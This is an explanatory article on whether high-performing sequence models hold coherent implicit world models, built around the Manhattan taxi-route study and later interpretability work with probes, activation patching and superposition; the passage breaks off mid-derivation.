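# High-performing sequence models with incoherent implicit world models

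## Sequence models, world models and the claim that competence requires one

A sequence model is a computer program, usually a neural network, that predicts the next item in a sequence from the items before it. Large language models are sequence models of text. Researchers have also trained smaller ones on driving directions, board games, sums and planetary orbits, partly because they can check a model's output against the known rules of these domains. Some of these models predict almost perfectly, yet tests suggest that the picture of the world behind their predictions is incoherent, meaning that no single consistent set of situations and rules matching the real world could produce it. In the best-known case, *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks on Manhattan taxi routes. The networks produced a legal turn nearly every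 time, but their output implied a map with physically impossible streets.

Such results bear on an old dispute about whether competent behaviour requires an internal model of the world. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces it to the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik, who argued in 1943 that an organism with a "small-scale model" of reality in its head could try out alternatives before acting. By the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on such models, arguing that "the world is its own best model". Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent with a certain broad kind of competence must have learned a predictive model of its environment. A highly accurate network with an incoherent world model appears to be a counterexample.

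### Next-token prediction

A sequence is made up of tokens, which are words or pieces of words in text and can be compass directions in a taxi route. Suppose a model receives a starting point, a destination and the turns "North, North, East". It outputs a probability for every possible next token, perhaps 0.7 for East, 0.25 for North and the rest spread over the other directions and a token that ends the route. Training adjusts the network's parameters to make the turn the taxi actually took more probable. Repeating this process over millions of routes is called next-token prediction. To produce a new route, a program picks a token from the model's output, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again.

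One-step predictions of this kind add up to a probability for the whole sequence. For tokens x₀ to xₙ, as Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, sets out,

p(x₀, …, xₙ) = p(x₀) · p(x₁ | x₀) · … · p(xₙ | x₀, …, xₙ₋₁).

The training data contain turns, and this objective has no term for streets or intersections. If the network learns anything like a map, it does so because a map helps to predict turns.

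Most current sequence models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes in information from earlier positions in the sequence, and a second operation transforms the list at each position separately. The last layer produces the probabilities for the next token. The intermediate numbers are called activations, and they carry any information the network computes about the taxi's current position.

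### States and transitions

Suppose a town has one two-way street with four intersections, A, B, C and D from west to east. Every taxi starts at A. The town's entire road system fits in a small table.

| Taxi is at | East leads to | West leads to |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | no street |
| B | C | A |
| C | D | B |
| D | no street | C |

The taxi's position is the state, the facts about the world at a given moment that determine what can happen next. The table is the transition function, the rule that gives the next state from the current state and the action. A sequence of directions does not list the state, so a model that needs the state must work it out from the turns so far.

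Mathematically, such a table is a deterministic finite automaton (DFA). A DFA has a finite set of states, a finite set of tokens, a start state, a set of accepting states and a transition function δ that assigns exactly one next state to each pair of state and token, so that δ(B, East) = C. Vafa and colleagues add a reject state. Every impossible move leads to this state and no move leads out of it, so a sequence is valid if it never reaches it. Games such as Othello can be described in the same way, with board positions as states. If the next state depends partly on chance, the transition function gives a probability for each possible next state instead of a single one.

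On the little street, the histories "East" and "East, East, West" both end at B, so the same continuations must be valid after each. B and C are different places, but both allow East or West as the next move. The difference appears only on the second move, because "East, East" is possible from B and impossible from C. A test that examines one predicted move at a time therefore cannot show whether a model has confused B with C.

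Vafa and colleagues prove that a model has recovered all of the DFA's valid sequences if its next-token predictions always include every permitted token and no forbidden one. They warn that predictions that are only nearly always valid guarantee very little. Their example is a version of Connect-4 in which players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full. A model that gives each column a probability of one seventh, regardless of earlier moves, contains no information about the board. Yet if the columns are 1,000 disks high, its next move is valid in more than 99% of states, because columns are seldom full.

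### Two meanings of "world model"

Researchers use "world model" to mean at least two things. One is a representation of the current state, such as something in the network that corresponds to the taxi being at C. The other is knowledge of transitions, such as the fact that East leads from C to D. A system could have the first without the second, like a passenger who has a satellite position but no street map. According to *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025), the term has no precise definition. A year later, Zhu still finds it "surprisingly ambiguous".

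The most careful definition of the first kind comes from Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* They cut the network at some intermediate layer, with activations Z. Let W be the world, α the process that turns the world into input data, and f₁ the part of the network that computes Z from those data. Then Z contains a world model M if there are two simple functions, φ from W to M and g from Z to M, such that

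φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w))) for every state of the world w.

In the taxi example, φ maps the state of the town to the taxi's intersection, while g computes the intersection from the network's activations alone. The equation requires the two results to match. Both functions have to be simple (g is commonly linear, a weighted sum), since a sufficiently elaborate g could do all the computation needed to locate the taxi. The equation only has to hold to a good approximation, so a network that combines a world model with rules of thumb could still satisfy it.

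Li and colleagues add conditions that exclude trivial cases. A world model is "learned" only if no equally simple function could compute it directly from the input. The four-intersection street fails this condition because the number of Easts minus the number of Wests gives the position, so finding the position in the activations would not show what the network itself had computed. A world model is "emergent" if no simple function could compute it from the output either. When the task is to report a text's sentiment, for instance, information about sentiment is to be expected in the middle layers. Finally, a world model is "causal" if its value determines at least some aspect of the network's output.

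Li and colleagues do not treat accurate prediction as proof of a world model. A program could predict every next board in tic-tac-toe from a stored table of move sequences, and they see no point in saying that such a program has a model of the game. Their definition covers only states, because they leave the effects of actions to future work. Richens and colleagues instead define a world model as an approximation to the transition function with a bounded error, and they explicitly distinguish this from a representation of states alone. Evidence about how well a network tracks a game board therefore neither confirms nor refutes their theorem. In its broad sense, the term "world model" covers information inside a system about both the states and the transitions of its environment. Such a model is implicit when nobody built it in.

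### Outputs, probes and interventions

The most direct way to look for an implicit world model is to study the model's outputs. A researcher feeds the model many sequences, records which continuations it treats as possible and compares them with the true DFA. This requires no access to the network's internals, and it tests what users care about. But outputs do not determine the mechanism that produced them. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, point out that two models with identical behaviour may produce it in radically different ways, one robustly and the other by brittle shortcuts. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, apply the point to the taxi model. A garbled map reconstructed from its routes could mean that the network contains a garbled map, or equally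 that it contains a good map but sometimes loses track of its position on it.

Two mechanisms that give the same outputs on familiar inputs may give different outputs on unfamiliar ones. Inputs are in distribution if they resemble the training data and out of distribution if training rarely or never included anything like them. A network trained only on rides that head steadily east could pass every ordinary test with the rule "answer East until the destination", but the rule would fail on a ride that doubles back, which is out of distribution. Many of the most informative output tests use out-of-distribution inputs. Failing such a test shows that something has broken but doesn't identify which part.

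A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read some fact, such as which intersection the taxi is at, from a network's activations, and then tests on sequences it has not seen. High accuracy shows that the information is present in a readily usable form, provided that the same probe does much worse on a control such as an untrained network, but it does not show that the network uses the information. Li and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which half of a layer's activations contain a perfect world model and all later layers take their input from the other half. Amnesic probing checks for use directly by removing what the probe found and measuring the effect on behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) recounts that the original work on this method found that a probe's accuracy need not match how much the information matters to the task.

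*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that in Qwen3 14B a word's broader category was often linearly readable, but the directions that encoded it only weakly affected the model's word predictions. Two Llama models scored relatively well on both counts, so the mismatch is not universal and has to be checked in each model.

A causal intervention can test whether a network uses the information in its activations. The researcher edits the activations and observes whether the output changes as it should if the network uses that information. Li and colleagues cite a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, in which one neuron tracked the reviewer's sentiment. The network wrote negative text when the experimenters fixed that neuron at zero and positive text when they fixed it at one.

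Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, applied both probes and an intervention called activation patching to a transformer that counts shapes in images. Activation patching copies activations from one run of the network into another. They ran the network on an image with two objects and on the same image with one object removed, then copied the activations at the remaining object from the first run into the second. In the middle layers, this changed the answer from one to two, although probes could recover the count only poorly from those activations. In the final layers, probes could recover the count from the activations at that object with over 90% accuracy, but copying them didn't change the answer. The pattern held across 20 pairs of images. The network is small and its task artificial, but the experiment shows that a probe can detect information that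 has no effect on the output and miss information that does.

Interventions have their own weaknesses. Barez and colleagues caution that an edit may affect several features at once, or produce the expected behaviour by a pathway the network does not normally use. A failed edit is also inconclusive, because a transformer may write the same information at several layers, and changing one layer may not be enough. Richens and colleagues raise a more philosophical worry, that the argument from interventions risks being circular. Crediting a system with a world model because it responds sensibly to every edit, as if the world itself had changed, assumes a competence that already implies a causal model of the world.

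### The necessity claim and two readings of the evidence

The necessity claim holds that any system competent over a broad enough range of tasks must contain a model of its environment. In the version Richens and colleagues prove, an agent observes its environment fully and receives goals, such as reaching one state and then another. Its regret is how far its chance of success falls short of the best possible. If regret stays below a fixed bound across a sufficiently varied set of goals, including goals with many steps, then the agent's choices alone determine the environment's transition probabilities to within a calculable error. The agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, therefore contains this information, but the theorem does not establish whether the agent uses it to plan.

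The cases can be read as refuting the claim that competence requires a world model, since the networks perform very well but the tests find no coherent world model in them. The networks may instead have what Quanta Magazine calls "bags of heuristics", large collections of disconnected rules of thumb that together approximate the right answer. If enough such rules can direct a taxi across Manhattan, Brooks was right about at least this task.

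The other reading is that the networks were never competent in the sense the claim assumes. Predicting the next token on familiar sequences is a single, narrow task. Most of the taxi models often produced invalid routes once the researchers forced detours on them, as one would expect of systems without broad competence. On this reading, the theorem does not apply to these models because they do not meet its condition, and their incoherence is to be expected because their training required only next-token prediction. Beckmann and colleagues' distinction between having an accurate map and using it reliably also weakens the case for refutation, since some of the networks may contain a better model than their outputs suggest.

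The choice between the readings depends on two measurements that are easy to confuse, one of the system's competence and one of its world model. A true counterexample would need low regret over varied multi-step goals and a policy that does not encode the transitions. A poor score on a probe for the current state would not be enough to show that the transitions are missing. Defenders of the second reading have to measure competence independently of the tests for a world model. If they treated every sign of an incoherent model as proof of incompetence, no experiment could count against the necessity claim.

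## Manhattan taxi routes: near-perfect directions and an impossible street map

Navigation software normally uses a search algorithm to find routes through a map that surveyors have made. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether a network trained only on turn-by-turn directions would learn the street map itself. If so, a company with enough trip data could map a city that nobody had surveyed. They tested this on Manhattan, where the true map is available for comparison.

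### The rides and the networks

The raw data are New York taxi records from January to March 2014. Each record gives the coordinates of a pickup and a drop-off, but not the route between them. After removing duplicates and rides outside Manhattan, Vafa and colleagues had about 3.4 million rides. They matched both ends of each ride to the nearest intersection in a graph of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Every street has a length and one of eight compass directions. No intersection has two streets leaving in the same direction, so a starting point and a list of directions determine a route. The median intersection has only two legal moves.

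The team then had to generate the routes, and they made three datasets. For shortest paths, they computed the shortest route for every ride. For noisy shortest paths, they created 50 versions of the city, adding a random amount to the length of each street to imitate traffic, and computed the shortest routes in each version. The random walks don't use the taxi records. Each walk starts at a random intersection, takes random legal turns, and has a random length between 3 and 100.

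A training sequence consists of the origin, the destination, the turns and an end token. The team trained two sizes of transformer on each dataset, both using OpenAI's GPT-2 architecture, and analysed whichever predicted held-out routes better.

| Training data | Routes | Tokens | Network analysed | Passes over the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 2.9 million | 120 million | 89.3 million parameters, 12 layers | until it overfitted |
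| Noisy shortest paths | 31 million | 1.7 billion | 1.5 billion parameters, 48 layers | 5 |
| Random walks | 91 million | 4.7 billion | 1.5 billion parameters, 48 layers | 1 |

The training and test data share no origin-destination pairs, so a network could not succeed by repeating a memorized route. When the team took each network's most probable token at every step, between 96% and 99% of entire routes were valid. The shortest-paths model found the true shortest route 97% of the time. For the noisy-paths model, 94% of routes were the shortest in one of the noisy versions of the city.

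### Exact and nearly exact prediction

Vafa and colleagues treat these routes as a DFA in which each state pairs the taxi's current intersection with its destination. The state includes the destination because the end token is legal only at the destination. With one extra state for finished routes, the DFA has almost 21 million valid states.

Write V(q) for the set of continuations, of any length, that are valid from state q. Write A(s) for the set that the model accepts after the history s, meaning that it gives every token in them a positive probability at the point where the token comes. The model has recovered the DFA if

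A(s) = V(q) for every valid state q and every history s that leads to q.

This condition can't be checked directly because the sets of continuations are far too large. By Proposition 2.3 in the paper, it is equivalent to the single-token condition from the previous section, under which the model gives positive probability to exactly the legal next tokens after every valid history. One direction is immediate, because if two sets of continuations match, so do their one-token members. For the other direction, a continuation is valid exactly when each of its tokens is legal at its point in the sequence, because no move leads out of the reject state. The model accepts the continuation exactly when each token has positive probability at that point. So if the legal tokens are exactly those with positive probability after every valid history, the model accepts exactly the valid continuations.

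The proposition requires the moves a model accepts to match the legal moves after every history. Earlier researchers scored chess and Othello networks by the share of their top predictions that were legal, but this common measure doesn't fully test that requirement. A score of 99% leaves open what happens in the remaining 1% and whether the model would accept the other legal moves.

The Connect-4 variant from the previous section shows how bad the gap can be. With columns of 1,000 disks, the game has 1,001⁷ states, one for each combination of column heights. In 1,000⁷ of them, or 99.3%, no column is full and a uniform guess is certain to be legal. Yet a model that guesses this way would almost never complete a game. The game ends after 7,000 moves with exactly 1,000 disks in each column, and uniform random choices produce that result about once in a hundred billion attempts. States where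 a guess can be illegal are rare, but every complete game passes through some of them.

### States that differ only later

A better test needs continuations long enough to separate one state from another. Two histories are equivalent if the same continuations are valid after both. The Myhill-Nerode theorem, proved in the 1950s, states that a DFA can describe a set of sequences if and only if there are finitely many classes of equivalent histories, and that the smallest such DFA has one state per class. So for any two states in the smallest DFA, at least one continuation is valid from one and invalid from the other, though it may be long.

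Vafa and colleagues build two definitions on this theorem. The Myhill-Nerode interior of two states is the set of continuations valid from both. The Myhill-Nerode boundary is the set of continuations valid from one state but not the other, each ending at the first token that is valid from only one state.

On the four-intersection street from the previous section, "East" and "West" are in the interior of B and C. The boundary includes "East, East", which is valid from B but not from C, and the longer sequence "West, East, East, East". It excludes "East, East, West" because the first two moves already separate the two states. The order of the states matters, since the continuations that are valid from C but not from B give a different boundary, whose shortest sequence is "West, West".

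A model can easily confuse two states with a large interior without visible consequences. The paper illustrates this with two Connect-4 boards that have the same legal next moves. The shortest continuation that distinguishes them is four moves long, and some are 30 moves long.

### Compression and distinction

The metrics compare the true boundary with the one implied by the model. Take two states q₁ and q₂, a history s₁ that leads to q₁ and a history s₂ that leads to q₂. Let T be the true boundary, with continuations valid from q₁ and not from q₂. Let M be the model's boundary, which has the same definition except that acceptance by the model after s₁ and s₂ takes the place of validity. Then

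boundary recall = |T ∩ (A(s₁) ∖ A(s₂))| / |T|

boundary precision = |M ∩ (V(q₁) ∖ V(q₂))| / |M|

where the bars count the members of a set and ∖ means "in the first set but not in the second". Recall is the share of the real differences between two states that the model reproduces. Precision is the share of the differences in the model's output that are real. If a model accepted "East, East" after a history ending at B and also after one ending at C, it would miss a real difference and lose recall. If it accepted "North" after one of these histories only, it would lose precision, because the town has no street to the north.

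For the distinction metrics, Vafa and colleagues draw pairs of different states and report both precision and recall. For the compression metric, they draw two histories that lead to the same state. The same continuations are valid after both, so the true boundary is empty and recall is undefined. Precision is 1 if the model's boundary is also empty and 0 otherwise, so a model fails a pair if it accepts any continuation after one history but not the other.

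Neither the compression test nor the distinction test is enough alone. The uniform Connect-4 model accepts the same continuations after every history, so it has perfect compression but zero distinction recall.

Applying these definitions to a real network requires approximations. A trained transformer gives every token at least a tiny probability, so every continuation would count as accepted if "positive probability" were taken literally. The team therefore counts a continuation as accepted only if each token's probability exceeds a threshold ε, which they set at 0.01. For compression, they pick a random state and take two random walks backwards from it to get two histories of equal length. They then sample 30 complete continuations from the model after one history and check every token after the other. The pair fails if any token falls below the threshold. For distinction, they use 1,000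 pairs of states, compute the true boundary from continuations of five moves, and estimate the model's boundary from 30 samples.

Because 30 samples can miss a discrepancy, the compression score is an upper bound on what a complete search would give. But the measure is also strict, since one disagreement is enough for a pair to fail. Thirty continuations of 50 moves contain 1,500 tokens, so if the two histories disagreed independently at only one token in 2,000, about half of all pairs would fail. A compression score of 0.50 therefore means that half the pairs contain some disagreement, but it gives very little information about how frequent disagreements are.

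### The scores

Vafa and colleagues ran their metrics alongside two older tests. The next-token test measures how often the model's most probable token is legal. The state probe, which is linear, predicts the taxi's intersection from the network's last layer.

| Model | Next-token test | State probe | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
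| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| True map | 1.00 | n/a | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The standard errors are 0.02 or less. The scores of 1.00 on the next-token test are rounded, and no trained model was perfect. By the older tests, all three trained networks appear to have recovered Manhattan's street map. On the compression test, however, the two shortest-path models fail on at least 90% of pairs, and the random-walk model fails on half. The random-walk model's compression score rose to 100% when the team tested only single-token continuations, so its failures appear only with longer continuations.

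The distinction scores of the two shortest-path models need careful interpretation. A perfect predictor of shortest routes would give almost no probability to a legal turn that leads the wrong way, because no route in its training data takes one. But recovery in the sense of Proposition 2.3 requires the model to accept that turn. So the better such a network predicts shortest routes, the lower its distinction recall will tend to be, whatever map it contains. Compression is a fairer test for these models because the shortest way onward from an intersection is the same however the taxi got there, but they still do very badly on it.

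The random-walk model separates different states almost perfectly, and a probe can read its position almost perfectly, but it often gives different continuations after two histories that end in the same place. Beckmann and colleagues, who re-ran the test and got 0.52, argue that the failure arises along the continuation, not at the point where the two histories meet. Vafa and colleagues noticed only that the shortest-paths model's compression gets worse as the number of two-way streets at an intersection rises, which they do not explain. The standard is attainable, since a network trained on random Othello games came close to perfect scores on the same three measures.

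Random walks produced a much better result than real trips. The random-walk model was larger than the shortest-paths model and had far more data, but size can't explain its lead over the noisy-paths model, which has the same architecture. The noisy-paths model also processed more tokens, about 8.4 billion over five passes against 4.7 billion in one. The content of the routes differs, however. MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* (2024), a news article about the study, suggests that random sequences may help because they show a network a wider variety of possible next steps. The random-walk data also contained about three times as many distinct routes, so this comparison can't fully separate the effect of variety within each route from the effect of the number of routes.

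### How far the scores depend on the threshold

The tests use a chosen value of ε, and the team repeated them with other values. The random-walk model's results vary a good deal with ε.

| Threshold ε | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.0001 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 0.000001 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

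These values come from smaller samples than the main results, which is why the second row has 0.46 where the main table has 0.50. With a very low threshold, the network resembles the uniform Connect-4 model. Almost every continuation is accepted, so histories agree whether or not they lead to the same state. A high threshold rejects legal but unlikely moves, so small differences in probability become disagreements.

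Vafa and colleagues conclude that every model is incoherent at every threshold. This is strictly correct, because no row scores 1.00 on every measure. The conclusion is also robust for the shortest-path models, neither of which scores above 0.50 on distinction at any threshold. I would put it less strongly for the random-walk model, because at a threshold of 0.0001 four in five pairs pass the compression test and distinction is nearly perfect. At that threshold, the network looks like a good but faulty copy of the map.

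The models rank similarly under other acceptance rules. One rule accepts the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability exceeds a threshold. At a threshold of 99.9%, the random-walk model scores 0.73 on compression and 1.00 on both distinction measures, while the shortest-paths model scores 0.31 on compression and 0.35 and 0.22 on the distinction measures. Another rule accepts a fixed number of the highest-ranked tokens, which suits a street map poorly because intersections have different numbers of exits. The number of samples matters less. Increasing it from 10 to 30 continuations lowers the shortest-paths model's compression score only from 0.14 to 0.10.

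### Drawing the implied map

A score of 0.50 is hard to picture, so Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the street map that each network's routes imply. They had each network produce a route for each of 6,400 random pairs of origin and destination. An algorithm then searched for streets that would make those routes possible, keeping every intersection at its real location.

The algorithm follows each route turn by turn. If the map so far has a street in the required direction, the algorithm takes it. Otherwise it adds the real street in that direction, if there is one. It invents a street only when Manhattan has no such street, and it chooses the end point from which the most of the following turns make sense. In the standard setting, an intersection can have at most four outgoing streets, as in the real graph, and no street can be longer than half a mile. The algorithm discards any route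 it can't fit under these rules. The procedure is designed to favor the network, because a set of entirely valid routes always yields a map made of real streets.

The map from the random-walk model was incoherent. Some streets had impossible orientations, such as one labeled northwest that ran east, and others would have needed flyovers to cross the streets below. Even with these streets, the algorithm had to discard 1,987 of the 6,400 routes. When the team allowed eight streets per intersection and streets up to a mile long, the algorithm still discarded 1,323 routes, and the map was no more coherent.

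A network with a perfect map could produce false streets if it occasionally output a wrong turn. To test this explanation, the team took valid routes from the true map and changed the label of a turn in 20% of them, because about 20% of the random-walk model's routes were invalid. The algorithm turned these altered routes into a map much closer to the real Manhattan. Random errors at the same rate therefore do not explain how far the model's map is from the real one.

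The control is less decisive against the alternative that Beckmann and colleagues raise, that the network has an accurate map but sometimes gets the taxi's location wrong. Changing single labels does not imitate this kind of error. After a changed label, the rest of the route still continues from the taxi's real intersection, so the algorithm can repair the damage by adding a short street beside the real one. If a network instead placed the taxi several blocks from its real intersection, the turns that followed would fit the wrong neighbourhood, and the algorithm would have to invent a long street to get there.

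The random pairs were also unusual trips for the networks. Across the three models, over 95% of routes were valid on ordinary test pairs, but only 65% to 80% were valid on the random ones. According to Beckmann and colleagues, the trips used for the random-walk map had a median distance of 32 moves, compared with 9 in that model's training data. To test whether the unusual trips explained the impossible streets, Vafa and colleagues drew new maps from 50,000 routes whose end points followed the training distribution. More than 95% of these routes were valid, but the remaining errors still implied impossible streets, so the long trips made errors more frequent but the impossible streets did not depend on them. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), which uses the same taxi benchmark, selects its test trips so that false streets are more likely to reflect the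 model's map than the difficulty of planning far ahead.

### Detours

The detour test measures whether the network can still give valid directions when a trip doesn't go to plan, which is when its faulty map could affect a passenger. The network chooses its most probable turn as usual, but at each step the experimenters have a fixed probability of replacing that choice with another legal turn. A random detour can be any legal turn, while an adversarial detour is the legal turn the network ranks lowest. The experimenters always leave a valid way to reach the destination within the limit of 100 moves. The table gives the share of routes that remained valid.

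| Detours | Model | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Shortest paths | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random | Noisy shortest paths | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random | Random walks | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| Adversarial | Shortest paths | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Adversarial | Noisy shortest paths | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
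| Adversarial | Random walks | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.51 |

The standard errors reach 0.05, so small differences between cells mean little. Beckmann and colleagues later got 63% for the random-walk model in the hardest condition, compared with the original 51%. They also confirmed that the two shortest-path models almost never succeed in that condition.

An average held-out route in the shortest-paths data has about 39 turns. If each turn has a 1% chance of a detour, roughly a third of routes of that length will contain at least one, and roughly a third of the routes failed. A single forced turn was apparently usually enough to ruin the rest of the trip. At 10%, fewer than one route in 50 of that length would avoid every detour, and the model completed between 6% and 8% of routes.

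The experiment put wrong turns in the taxi's history and left the street map unchanged, although Vafa described the drop to MIT as the effect of closing 1% of the streets. In the shortest-paths data, every route takes the shortest way to its destination, so a history that contains a wrong turn is out of distribution, and the network had no examples of recovering from one. A driver with a street map would look up the new position and carry on, but these two networks lack that ability. Random walks consist largely of turns that lead nowhere in particular, so the random-walk model was trained on billions of tokens of routes that continue after such turns.

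Vafa and colleagues take the detour results as support for their metrics, because the random-walk model does best on both. With only three models, two of them nearly alike, this is suggestive at most. The detour results also make the shortest-path models weaker counterexamples to the necessity claim, because although their outputs are incoherent, they are competent only on trips that go to plan. The random-walk model is harder for defenders of the claim to explain. It was fairly competent at reaching destinations, completing 97% of routes with half its turns open to random replacement, but it still failed half the compression pairs. Reconciling these results requires examining what the compression test and the map drawing detect in this network.

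### Conclusions and admitted limits

Vafa and colleagues conclude that a generative model can perform impressive tasks with an incoherent world model, but that the incoherence makes it fragile when the task changes slightly. They report similar failures for large language models on seating puzzles. Their larger concern is science, where researchers already train sequence models on proteins, genes and chemical data, and some hope to learn from a trained model how the domain works. If the model predicts well without having recovered the underlying structure, these researchers may draw false conclusions from it, and in an unfamiliar domain they have no equivalent of Manhattan's street map to check those conclusions against.

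"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" acknowledges as its main limitation that its metrics apply only to deterministic finite automata (DFAs). The tester must also know the true rules to compute the boundaries. Cities, board games and simple logic puzzles meet these conditions, but most scientific problems don't. The researchers expect the ideas of compression and distinction to carry over to richer settings but leave this to later work. MIT reports that they plan to study problems whose rules are only partly known next.

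## Inside the taxi model: an accurate map that is sometimes misread

In the output tests, the random-walk model distinguished different intersections almost perfectly and usually handled detours, but it failed half the compression pairs and its routes implied impossible streets. To find out why, Beckmann and colleagues examined the activations of the same network, which Vafa and colleagues had released. They conclude that the network contains an accurate map of Manhattan and makes errors when it loses track of the taxi's position on it.

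### Intersections

Each layer of a transformer adds its results to a running list of numbers at every token, called the residual stream. In this network the list has 1,600 numbers, so it is a point in a space of 1,600 dimensions. Beckmann and colleagues collected these points for many visits to an intersection v, averaged them to get a centre c_v, and subtracted the overall average c̄:

u_v = c_v − c̄

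The result u_v is the network's direction for intersection v. The method locates the taxi during a new ride by finding the intersection whose centre is nearest to the current residual stream. On 4,000 held-out rides, it gave the right intersection 99.7% of the time at layer 18 of 48. In a second set of rides, it was at least 90% accurate at 99.6% of the 4,497 intersections the taxis visited, and its lowest accuracy at any intersection was 78%.

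The directions also reflect geography. A linear formula fitted to the directions for 80% of the intersections predicted the latitude and longitude of the rest with an R² of 0.988, where 1 is a perfect fit. The same procedure on an untrained network gave about 0.5. Beckmann and colleagues do not show that the network uses these coordinates.

Being able to read information accurately from the network does not show that the network uses it, so Beckmann and colleagues also ran an intervention that "teleports" the taxi. They chose two intersections, X and T, that are each one move from the same destination but require different moves. Suppose the destination is east of X and north of T. The prompt takes the taxi to X, so the correct answer is East. They then subtract the direction representing X from the residual stream at layer 11 and add the one representing T. If the network uses this information,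 it should now answer North.

In 200 scenes of this kind, the edit made the network choose the correct move for T 93.0% of the time. The network never chose that move without the edit, and chose it in 8.0% of scenes when the edit used the directions of random intersections. Across all 24,877 suitable scenes, the edit succeeded more than half the time for 94.0% of the intersections tested. A separately trained linear probe also read the position with 98% accuracy, but its directions moved the taxi in at most 59.0% of scenes. This is another case where the information a probe can read is not quite the information the network uses.

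### Streets

These results concern states, but a street map also needs transitions between them. Beckmann and colleagues tested for transitions in two ways. In the steering test, they inserted an intersection's direction into a neutral input, fed the network a move, and measured which of 4,516 intersection directions grew most. On the four-intersection street from the first section, they would insert B, feed East, and check that C grows. Across 8,934 real streets, the direction for the correct next intersection grew most in 76.6% of cases and was among the top five in 93.3%.

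The probing test uses ordinary rides and eight linear probes, one for each compass direction. Each probe predicts which intersection the taxi would reach if it moved in that direction, whether or not it does. The probes were right for 89.2% of queries at intersections absent from their training data. Probes trained on shuffled answers were right for 0.03%.

The probe might succeed even if the network had no information about streets. Since the coordinates are linearly readable, the probe could learn that East usually shifts the taxi by one block and predict the next intersection from geometry. The steering test rules this out because the network itself has to produce the next intersection. The test's weakness is its artificial input, which lacks the history that the network normally relies on. In a smaller network, the steering score fell during much of the training while the probing score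 rose, so Beckmann and colleagues treat successful steering as sufficient but not necessary evidence that a network has information about streets.

The evidence is clearer for legal moves. When the team applied the network's own output step to each intersection's centre, it produced exactly the right set of legal moves for 99.4% of intersections. Always guessing the most common set would be right for 9.6%.

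### Tracking the taxi and choosing a turn

The network locates the taxi mainly from its own record of where the taxi has recently been, rather than by adding up all the turns since the start of the ride. When Beckmann and colleagues removed the position information from every earlier step of rides with 27 to 34 moves, the accuracy of reading the current position fell from 99.8% to 14.8%. Accuracy was 60.0% when they spared the most recent position, 91.7% when they spared the last six, and 99.2% when they spared the last twenty. Removing an equally large random part of the activations had no effect. The network therefore combines the latest move with a window of past positions, so it can recover from a single misreading.

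The taxi's position determines which turns are legal but not which of them leads to the destination. For this, the network has what Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass, a two-dimensional plane in the residual stream in which the angle gives the bearing from the taxi to its destination, with a median error of 18.1°. When they set the compass to bearings they chose and let the network drive for up to 12 moves, it followed those bearings with the same median error. When they deleted the compass, at least 99.5% of moves remained legal, but the share of 18- to 32-move trips that reached the destination fell from 94% to 23%.

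Both signals contribute to the scores from which the network computes its next-token probabilities. The intersection directions give legal moves a score near +12 and illegal moves one near −4, with almost no preference for legal moves that lead towards the goal. Turning the compass to point towards the goal instead of away from it changes the preference among legal moves by about 2. On these figures, the compass is much too weak to make an illegal move outscore the legal ones while the position signal is correct, so an illegal move usually requires an error in the position signal.

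### Superposition and affordance packing

The network stores directions for more than 4,500 intersections in a space of 1,600 dimensions, and 244 dimensions account for 90% of the variation among them. A space can hold only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, so many of these directions must overlap. Researchers call this superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines as representing more features than there are dimensions. A feature is any property the network represents, such as being at a particular intersection. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated the effect in small artificial networks and suggested that real networks are "noisily simulating larger, highly sparse networks".

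Features with overlapping directions interfere with each other. In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) gives an example with five directions in a plane, spaced 72° apart. Projecting the activations onto a feature's direction measures how strongly that feature is present. If a feature and its neighbour are both present with strength 1, the neighbour adds cos 72° ≈ 0.31 to the reading, making it 1.31. If only the neighbour is present, the reading is 0.31 when it should be 0. Networks can tolerate such errors if few features are present at once, because small readings can then count as zero. Taxi positions should suit this arrangement well, since the taxi is at only one intersection at a time.

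The overlaps in the taxi network are large, however. The cosine between an intersection's direction and the most similar other direction averages 0.67. Let T be the true intersection, W the one with the most similar direction, and s the strength with which the network writes T into the residual stream. The two readings are then roughly

reading(T) = s + noise along T

reading(W) = 0.67s + noise along W

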